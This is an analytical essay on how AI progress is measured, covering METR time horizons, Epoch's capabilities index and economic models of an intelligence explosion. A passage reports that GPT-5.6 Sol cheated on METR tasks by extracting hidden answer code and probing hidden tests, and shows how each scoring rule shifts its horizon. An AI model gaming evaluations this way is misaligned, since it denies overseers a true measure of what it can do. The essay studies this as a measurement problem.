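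The lengths of the longest tasks are the least certain. Of the 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, METR timed people on only five and relied on estimates for the rest. It calculates that about 80% of such estimates are within a factor of four of the true length. The longest estimates are also likely to be too long, since extreme values in noisy data are often partly due to error. By one method, which METR calls very uncertain, correcting for this would lower the horizons of the best models by about 30%.

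These errors matter less to the overall trend than to any one model's score. The increase from GPT-4's 3.5 minutes to Opus 4.6's 12 hours is nearly eight doublings, so halving the last figure would remove only one. The errors could more easily undermine a claim that growth has recently sped up, because that claim compares the last few doublings with the earlier ones.

### Has progress sped up since 2024?

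Epoch AI reports in *AI capabilities progress has sped up* that the best score on its index rose about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than before. The earlier rate was therefore about 8 points a year.

This claim requires an interval scale because it compares gains on different parts of the index. Suppose we count every point below the best score of April 2024 as 1.9 points and leave the points above it unchanged. All models keep their order, but the best score rises at the same rate before and after that date.

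Epoch has a good reason to reject the stretched scale. On Epoch's own scale, equal gains multiply the odds of success on a given benchmark by equal factors, whereas the stretched scale would need a formula with a kink in it. But Epoch can't check its formula across the whole range on one benchmark, because GPT-4's contemporaries score close to zero on the hardest current tests, and current models score close to 100% on the tests that used to separate GPT-4 from its rivals. Epoch has to connect the early and late parts of the scale through overlapping benchmarks and models. If it misjudges the slopes of the newer benchmarks, it will also misjudge how much faster recent models have improved.

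METR's time horizons also suggest a faster pace, doubling every 89 days since 2024, compared with every 196 days since 2019. This comparison treats every doubling as equal progress, whether from one minute to two or from eight hours to sixteen. If doublings get easier as the horizons get longer, the same record could show steady progress in ability.

The measured trend also depends on which models are counted. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, from the newsletter thezvi, describes a METR investigation of Anthropic from November 2026. METR estimated that capabilities were advancing at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. According to thezvi, public models alone could be read as showing a single jump in an otherwise steady trend, but including unreleased models rules out that reading. This evidence for acceleration depends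 on data that outsiders rarely see, as well as on a scale where a point represents the same amount of progress as it did two years earlier.

### Different rules for success

A 50% success rate is an arbitrary threshold, and METR also reports the horizon at 80%. For Claude Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon is about 12 hours and the 80% horizon is about 70 minutes. Saying that the model "can do 12-hour tasks" may suggest that it does them reliably, when it fails about half of them.

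If β is the same for all models, the 80% horizon is a fixed fraction of the 50% horizon, so switching between them is a change of unit and doesn't change the doubling time. METR finds very similar trends at both thresholds. But if β differs between models, the choice of threshold can change which model is ahead. For example, if model A has a 50% horizon of ten hours and a β of 0.6, and model B has a 50% horizon of six hours and a β of 1, then A's 80% horizon is about one hour and B's is an hour and a half.

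Measured horizons also depend on the statistical fit. Even the best models sometimes fail tasks that take a person a few minutes. The formula predicts almost certain success on such tasks, so these failures make the fitted curve shallower, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% horizon. When METR tested this effect by counting every task shorter than 15 minutes as a success for Opus 4.6, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9.

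An intelligence measure is supposed to give higher numbers to more intelligent systems. In METR's test, a strictly better set of results received a lower 50% horizon, although the 80% horizon nearly doubled, as it should have. In March 2026, METR corrected an error that had caused a similar distortion. Its software had penalized steep curves, and removing the penalty lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. Other reasonable choices of curve would lower them by up to 35%.

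OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced the widest range. When METR tested it in June 2026, the model often cheated. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer, and in others it submitted work designed to reveal the hidden tests. METR (2026) calculated its horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
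| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, a gap equal to about 20 months of progress at one doubling every 131 days. The scoring rule also changes how the models rank. The Decoder notes that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had earlier reached at least 16 hours, so Sol is behind it under the standard rule but far ahead if cheating counts as success.

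METR considers none of the three figures robust. Counting cheating as failure seems right for someone who wants to hand work to the model, since the work doesn't get done. But finding a hidden answer takes some ability, and a model that cheated might have been able to do the task honestly. METR judged from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that Sol was not far ahead of its rivals.

### When the horizon becomes infinite

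A time horizon can go to infinity on a definite date without any dramatic change in the system. Suppose an AI makes fatal mistakes at a constant average rate during a task, measured per hour the task would take a person. If its developers reduce this rate by the same amount each year, the rate will reach zero on a definite date, and the time horizon will become infinite.

| Year | Fatal mistakes per 100 hours | Success on an eight-hour task | 50% horizon |
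|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 53% | 8.7 hours |
| 1 | 6 | 62% | 11.6 hours |
| 2 | 4 | 73% | 17.3 hours |
| 3 | 2 | 85% | 34.7 hours |
| 4 | 0 | 100% | Infinite |

The horizon grows hyperbolically, with an asymptote in year 4, while the error rate falls linearly. Ord therefore compares the horizon with the average time between mistakes, his example of a coordinate singularity. He writes that an infinite horizon would mean perfect reliability on the kinds of task in the test. Such a system might still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning, and other systems might solve much harder problems with much less computing power.

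A 50% horizon can become infinite even without perfect reliability. A model that succeeded on 60% of tasks at every length would have an infinite 50% horizon, but it would not reach 80% success at any length.

The same thing happens when a system catches up with people. If an AI does as well as a skilled person on tasks of every length, and that person succeeds more than half the time, no task is long enough to bring the AI's success rate down to 50%. Its horizon is infinite, yet it may be no more intelligent than the person. A second AI far better than any human would also have an infinite horizon. The measure therefore stops distinguishing between systems at about the point where the argument for an intelligence explosion moves from AI to AI+.

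### The dispute over faster-than-exponential forecasts

Some forecasters expect horizons to grow super-exponentially before then. In a simple version, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. Infinitely many doublings would then take only ten times as long as the first, much as in a speed explosion.

| Length of the first doubling | Source of the figure | Time until the horizon is infinite |
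|---|---|---|
| 196 days | METR's trend since 2019 | 5.4 years |
| 131 days | METR's trend since 2023 | 3.6 years |
| 89 days | METR's trend since 2024 | 2.4 years |

This calculation doesn't use the current horizon. If a 15-second horizon and a 15-hour horizon are now doubling at the same rate, the formula has both reaching infinity on the same date. That is a reason to be suspicious of a forecast that applies the formula whatever the starting horizon. The date also moves by three years depending on which part of METR's record we use.

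There is nevertheless a reasonable argument for such a curve. Someone who can manage a one-month project probably needs few new skills for a two-month project, whereas going from a one-minute to a two-minute task may require learning to plan. If later doublings do require less progress than earlier ones, steady improvement in the underlying skills would make the horizon grow super-exponentially, even if AI did not speed up its own development.

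It is not yet clear whether the trend is exponential or faster than exponential. METR found that an exponential curve fit the data for models released between 2019 and March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola did. Later estimates show a faster pace, but the acceleration may not be continuing. If each doubling since GPT-4 had taken 10% less time than the last, eight doublings would have cut the doubling time to 43% of its original value. With so few models and such wide error margins, even that would be hard to distinguish from a single change of pace in 2024.

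METR finds the most informative models the hardest to measure. In its February 2026 progress report, METR (2026) called the enlarged set of tasks nearly saturated, and it now warns that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable. Only five of the 228 tasks are that long, according to The Decoder. The time horizon would leave the measurable range almost at once whether it began accelerating towards infinity or kept doubling at its usual rate.

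The technology writer Ramez Naam thinks that forecasters are extrapolating from the wrong tasks. His *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares their curves with data on how OpenAI's staff use AI. He finds that the length of real research tasks the company's models could handle with an 80% success rate grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. It also fell behind AI 2027, a widely read scenario in which superintelligence arrives within a few years. Naam argues that benchmarks favour tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong, while real work is messier.

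His evidence bears on whether METR's horizon measures what matters, and no change of scale could reconcile the results on the two sets of tasks. But the evidence covers only a few months. The mix of work may also have shifted, because people tend to give a better assistant harder jobs, which would hold down its success rate at any given task length.

METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks, described in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but that models do worse on tasks that need judgement. They were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR also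 asked them to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff found none of them useful. Designing evaluations is part of AI research, so it is closer to the ability that Good's argument relies on than most programming exercises are. But because every attempt failed, the results can't show whether models are getting better at it, or how fast.

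## Can the effect on AI research serve as the measure?

Some economists who model AI research measure AI by the research labour it supplies, which avoids the question of what intelligence is. A system scores twice as high as another if it does the work of twice as many researchers. The argument for an intelligence explosion requires a scale like this, on which a higher score means, by definition, more help in building the next system.

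### Jones's equation

These models start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to explain how research raises a whole economy's productivity:

dA/dt = kL^λ A^(1−β)

A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers, and k sets the overall pace. The exponent λ (lambda) is at most 1, because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β (beta) is above 0 if later ideas are harder to find than earlier ones.

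Suppose λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4. Doubling the number of researchers then makes progress only about 1.5 times as fast. If technology doubles while the number of researchers stays the same, the percentage growth rate falls by 24%. A fixed number of researchers therefore can't sustain even exponential growth. Jones suggested that technology had kept growing exponentially because better technology let the population grow exponentially too.

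AI could supply researchers much faster than population growth does. Let A now be the computational efficiency of an AI that does research as well as a person, and let C be the computing power available to run it. The amount of AI labour is

L = CA

If a new version needs half as much computing power for the same work, the same computers can run twice as many copies. Putting CA in place of L in Jones's equation gives

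dA/dt = kC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

If C stays fixed, this is the growth equation dA/dt = kA^r with returns exponent r = 1 + λ − β. Growth is singular if λ is greater than β, that is, if the extra researchers from each improvement more than make up for the greater difficulty of the next one. Ord points out that Ray Solomonoff and Hans Moravec used the same idea decades earlier, in models where AI researchers speed up the development of computer chips.

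The next table compares two cases that differ only in β. In both, the first doubling of A takes a year.

| | λ = 0.6, β = 0.4 | λ = 0.6, β = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Returns exponent r | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Growth rate after A doubles | 15% higher | 13% lower |
| Length of the second doubling | 0.87 years | 1.15 years |
| Length of the third doubling | 0.76 years | 1.32 years |
| Time until A has doubled ten times | 5.8 years | 20.2 years |
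| Asymptote | 7.7 years | None |

### What the unit counts

On this scale, replacing A with its square or its logarithm means changing the rest of the model to match. If B = A², the amount of AI labour, L, is C√B. Writing L = CB would be a false claim about how many copies the computers can run, and counting the copies could refute it. Ratios of A therefore have a plain meaning, and if A amplifies itself at all, it is a self-amplifying capacity of the kind Chalmers called G.

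Counting copies is enough only if all the copies are equally capable, but most new AI systems are better than the old ones. In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) extend the unit by counting an improvement in ability as a doubling if it helps AI research as much as running twice as many copies would. They admit that the unit is less clear for systems that can't yet do all of AI research.

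The value of a better model on this scale depends on how well researchers work in parallel (λ). Suppose a new model doubles the pace of research. If λ is 1, twice as many copies of the old model would have achieved the same, so the improvement counts as one doubling. If λ is 0.5, it would have taken four times as many copies, so it counts as two doublings. If the new model finds a method that no number of old copies could have found, the improvement has no finite value on this scale.

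For current systems, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives a rough exchange rate between how capable a model is and how many copies of it are running. It derives the rate from earlier work on the trade-off between computing power for training a model and computing power for running it. The paper's figures imply that raising a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index by one point is worth about as much as running 16% to 35% more copies. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than its Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, so one copy of the newer model would be worth between 11 and 120 copies of the older one. Cunningham and colleagues warn that the exchange rate is out of date and combines two studies that covered different tasks and different generations of models.

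### Is the feedback strong enough?

Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, survey ways to estimate the strength of the feedback from past research. They report the ratio λ/β, which many writers also call r. This ratio differs from the returns exponent, but both are above 1 exactly when λ is greater than β. In the two cases above, λ/β is 1.5 and 0.75.

In the long run, the ratio is the number of times A doubles for each doubling of research effort. If efficiency doubles every year and research effort doubles every two years, the ratio is 2. This simple estimate assumes both have grown steadily. Erdil and colleagues also fit models that allow for random fluctuations and sudden jumps, such as the one in 2020 when the chess program Stockfish began to use neural networks.

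Whether the ratio exceeds 1 depends on the scale used to measure A. Suppose efficiency has doubled 0.8 times for each doubling of research effort. The square of efficiency has then doubled 1.6 times, so the same history seems to rule out an explosion if A is efficiency and to imply one if A is its square. But the threshold is 1 only on a scale where doubling A doubles the amount of labour. On the squared scale, A has to double twice to double the labour, so the threshold is 2.

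Erdil and colleagues suggest choosing a scale on which exponentially growing research effort should eventually lead to exponential growth in A. This criterion rules out using a chess program's Elo rating as A if the rating rises linearly as research effort grows exponentially. But it doesn't settle whether to use efficiency or its square, since both grow exponentially if either does. We need the labour definition to decide between them.

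Eth and Davidson report these central estimates of λ/β from Epoch AI:

| Field | Central estimate of λ/β |
|---|---|
| Computer vision | 1.4 |
| Data efficiency in reinforcement learning | 1.6 |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Solvers for logic problems (Boolean satisfiability) | 3.5 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |

The vision estimate is the most relevant to current AI, but its 90% range is 0.8 to 2.4, so it allows both an explosion and a fizzle. It also measures how efficiently models can be trained, whereas the number of copies depends on how efficiently they can be run.

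Another difficulty is deciding whose research to count. For chess programs, we could count the people who work on the leading programs or everyone who studies game-playing software. Suppose efficiency doubles four times while the first group doubles five times and the second doubles twice. The ratio is 0.8 for the first group and 2 for the second. Erdil and colleagues would like to choose the measure that best fits the data, but they often find that no measure of research effort fits much better than assuming that effort has no effect.

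Eth and Davidson's best guess for AI software is a ratio of about 1 to 4. They start from the estimates above and adjust upwards, perhaps by a factor of two for improvements made after the main training run and by another factor of two for gains in ability that efficiency figures miss. These adjustments are judgements, and the first estimate may be too high for a world with fixed hardware, because past researchers had more computing power for experiments every year, which may account for much of their progress. Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms also make experiments need less computing power, so the same computers can run more of them.

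The uncertainty greatly affects forecasts. In one of their examples, AI software first doubles in a month. With a ratio of 3, the next doublings take 19, 12 and 7.6 days. With a ratio of 0.7, they take 41, 55 and 74 days, but software still improves about 30-fold in the first year, so progress could be very fast at first even if it later fizzles out.

Some later models do not provide independent evidence about the ratio. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, by Davidson and Thomas Houlden, draws heavily on the same 2024 estimates as Eth and Davidson. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), adds feedback between different fields of research and from the wider economy, where higher output pays for more research. In their simulation, full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere lead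 to a singularity within six years. This shows that an explosion can occur even if software progress alone would not produce one, though the six-year figure comes from what they call a simple simulation.

### More researchers or better ones?

Ord objects that a model in which A is efficiency describes an "efficiency explosion", or more precisely a "labour explosion", rather than an intelligence explosion. After efficiency doubles ten times, the computers run 1,024 times as many AI researchers, but none of them needs to be more capable than the first.

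A toy model from Eth and Davidson begins with one AI researcher that writes one paper a month. Two papers' worth of progress doubles the software's efficiency, so the same hardware can run two researchers. Each later doubling takes more papers than the last.

| | Explosion | Fizzle |
|---|---|---|
| Papers needed for the first three doublings | 2, 3, 4.5 | 2, 6, 18 |
| Researchers at work during each doubling | 1, 2, 4 | 1, 2, 4 |
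| Months taken | 2, 1.5, 1.1 | 2, 3, 4.5 |

In this explosion, the number of researchers would go to infinity after eight months, but each one would still write one paper a month. Chalmers doesn't count a gain in speed alone as a gain in intelligence, and presumably he wouldn't count a gain in numbers alone either. If so, this explosion never produces AI++, although a large enough workforce might do everything that people worry AI++ would do.

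Ord nevertheless considers the labour model "something of a lower bound" on what might happen. AI researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent, and the best strategy presumably combines both kinds of improvement. This is a good reason to think the option of improving intelligence would make an explosion easier. But it doesn't establish that one would happen, because λ might be smaller than β or the researchers might run out of computing power for their experiments.

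He also says that no one has yet modelled a real intelligence explosion. Such a model would have to specify how much faster research goes when researchers become more able instead of more numerous. Eth and Davidson's unit converts every improvement in ability into an equivalent number of extra copies, but it doesn't determine how quickly ability will improve.

### Are ideas getting harder to find?

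Thorstad argues that falling research productivity is one reason to doubt that intelligence would grow fast enough for an explosion. His example is Moore's law, the observation that hardware capacity doubles about every two years. He cites a 2020 study by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who found that research productivity in semiconductors fell 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. The industry kept up the pace only by putting far more labour and capital into research.

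Bloom and colleagues measure output as percentage growth, so a doubling from 1,000 to 2,000 transistors counts the same as one from a billion to two billion. We could instead count the transistors added to a chip each year. At one doubling every two years, that number rises about three-million-fold in 43 years. Research effort rose only about 18-fold over the same period, so each unit of effort added about 165,000 times as many transistors at the end as at the beginning.

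| How we count a year's output | Change in yearly output | Change in output per unit of research |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage growth | None | Falls 18-fold |
| Points added to the fifth root of the transistor count | Rises about 20-fold | Almost none |
| Transistors added | Rises three-million-fold | Rises 165,000-fold |

Ideas got harder to find on the first count, stayed equally hard to find on the second and got easier to find on the third. The first count shows that a fixed amount of research would have brought ever slower percentage growth. But the amount of research isn't fixed in an intelligence explosion, so we also need to know how much labour each doubling supplies.

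Under Moore's law, chip capacity doubled about 21.5 times while research effort doubled about 4.2 times, a ratio of about 5, far above the threshold of 1. If effort rose steadily, each doubling of capacity took about 14% more research than the one before. Had each doubling also doubled the number of researchers, later doublings would have come faster and faster. Eth and Davidson cite similar estimates of the ratio, about 7 for hardware in general and 5 for AI chips between 2006 and 2022, though they think both may be somewhat too high.

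Thorstad's best-known example of declining research productivity is therefore compatible with an intelligence explosion. It doesn't show that one would happen, because new chips also need factories and the historical ratio may not last. Thorstad reports that many forecasters expect Moore's law to end this decade and that most of the others think it has already ended.

The result can also depend on whether we count output for one product or for a whole field. *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation* reports an objection by Aghion and colleagues that falling productivity for individual products doesn't settle whether ideas are getting harder to find in general. When a product becomes too hard to improve, businesses may replace it with a new one that has more room for improvement. Similarly, AI researchers might exhaust one design and move on to another.

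### Measuring the feedback directly

Cunningham and colleagues try to measure the feedback in current AI development. They ask whether AI could make its own progress accelerate even if the number of human researchers and the supply of computing power stopped growing. They multiply three quantities:

1. The return to research, which is how many times algorithmic efficiency doubles for each doubling of research effort. They estimate it at about 1, because both have roughly tripled each year.
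2. The percentage by which one more point on Epoch's index raises research effort. They have almost no direct evidence for this figure.
3. The number of index points gained from better algorithms. Their estimate comes to about 4.5 points for each doubling of efficiency.

With a return of 1, each doubling of efficiency has to add enough ability to double research effort. A doubling adds about 4.5 points, so each point has to raise research effort by about 15%.

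Cunningham and colleagues compare this threshold with a survey in which Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. If AI gave no help at the time of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a fourfold gain over the next 16 index points is about 9% per point. Reaching the threshold would have required a roughly tenfold gain. They conclude that AI progress is probably not yet self-sustaining, though they think the feedback is getting stronger.

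The index's scale does not affect this comparison. If Epoch doubled every score, the two models would be 32 points apart, a doubling of efficiency would raise the score by nine points, and the threshold would fall to about 7.5% per point. The fourfold gain would also be spread over twice as many points, at about 4.4% each, so it would miss the threshold by the same proportion. The index only connects algorithmic efficiency with research effort, and any other scale that keeps the same models in the same order would work.

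The choice of measure still matters for the two quantities the index connects. Cunningham and colleagues define algorithmic efficiency by how little computing power it takes to train a model to a given level. Researchers disagree about how fast this efficiency has improved, so the next table changes only the speed of improvement and keeps their other figures.

| Improvement in algorithmic efficiency per year | Extra research effort needed per index point |
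|---|---|
| 1.5-fold (training small models) | 42% |
| 2.5-fold (training the largest models) | 18% |
| 3-fold (the figure they use) | 15% |
| 10-fold (a recent estimate for all methods combined) | 7% |

With the last figure, the reported 9% would be above the threshold. But that estimate is from 2026, when research effort may already have been growing faster than threefold a year, which would raise the threshold again.

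Research effort is just as hard to measure. Cunningham and colleagues collect several figures, most of which come from the AI companies themselves:

| Figure | Who reported it | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity up 1.4 to 2 times | Technical workers surveyed by METR | Their own estimate of how much AI helps them |
| Productivity up about 4 times | Anthropic's staff, in the report published with Claude Mythos Preview | Their own estimate of how much Claude helps them |
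| Code merged per engineer per day up about 8 times from 2024 to mid-2026 | Anthropic | Lines of code |
| Claude's choices better than people's in 64% of cases, up from 50% for models released in 2025 | Anthropic | Quality of research decisions |
| Share of research computing used to run AI for coding up 100-fold in six months | OpenAI | Use of AI, not its results |

If we treated lines of code as research effort and spread the eightfold rise over the same 16 index points, each point would add about 14%, just below the threshold. But engineers with AI may write longer programs for the same purpose. Cunningham and colleagues say the fourfold estimate is also very likely too high, and it covers only people's own work, which is just part of research. If half of a project is waiting for experiments and AI makes the other half four times as fast, the whole project goes only 1.6 times as fast.

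An average over 16 points can also hide a recent change. If AI's help doubled productivity over the first 12 points and doubled it again over the last four, the average over all 16 would still be 9% per point, but the average over the last four would be 19%, above the threshold.

Spending could provide a check that doesn't rely on surveys. If a company spends its research budget efficiently, the share that goes on running AI models indicates how much its research depends on AI labour. At the exchange rates described earlier, an index point would raise total research effort by only 1.5% to 3% if AI labour took a tenth of the budget. To reach the threshold, AI labour would have to take more than half the budget at the higher exchange rate, and even the whole budget wouldn't quite be enough at the lower one. Cunningham and colleagues found almost no public data on this share.

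They also ask companies to publish the share of technical advances that AI produces. A share can't exceed 100%, so equal increases may have very different effects. Eth and Davidson note that once AI can do 95% of research tasks, people can put 20 times as much effort into each of the remaining tasks. At 97.5%, it would be 40 times as much. An increase from 95% to 97.5% would therefore double the effort per remaining task, just as an increase from 50% to 75% would.

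Even a large and accurately measured contribution from AI doesn't show that progress is accelerating. If AI made research four times as productive and then stopped improving, progress would speed up at first, but it would slow again as ideas became harder to find. The growth of AI's help therefore matters as well as its level. In Ramez Naam's figures on research tasks at OpenAI, the level rose, but far more slowly than forecasts of rapid acceleration implied.

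Progress can also accelerate in one part of AI research without accelerating overall. Suppose training a model involves two steps that cost the same, and AI can improve only the second. Cutting the cost of that step by 90% cuts the total cost by 45%, and cutting it by 99.9% cuts the total by only about 50%. Cunningham and colleagues expect such "growth spurts" because AI will probably be better at some parts of research than others.

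For the same reason, they distinguish the narrow abilities needed to improve AI from the broad ones that matter to the wider economy. Only the narrow ones have to improve for the feedback to continue. They think a near-term acceleration is more likely in the narrow abilities, perhaps with solutions to long-standing problems in mathematics but slow progress in messier fields.
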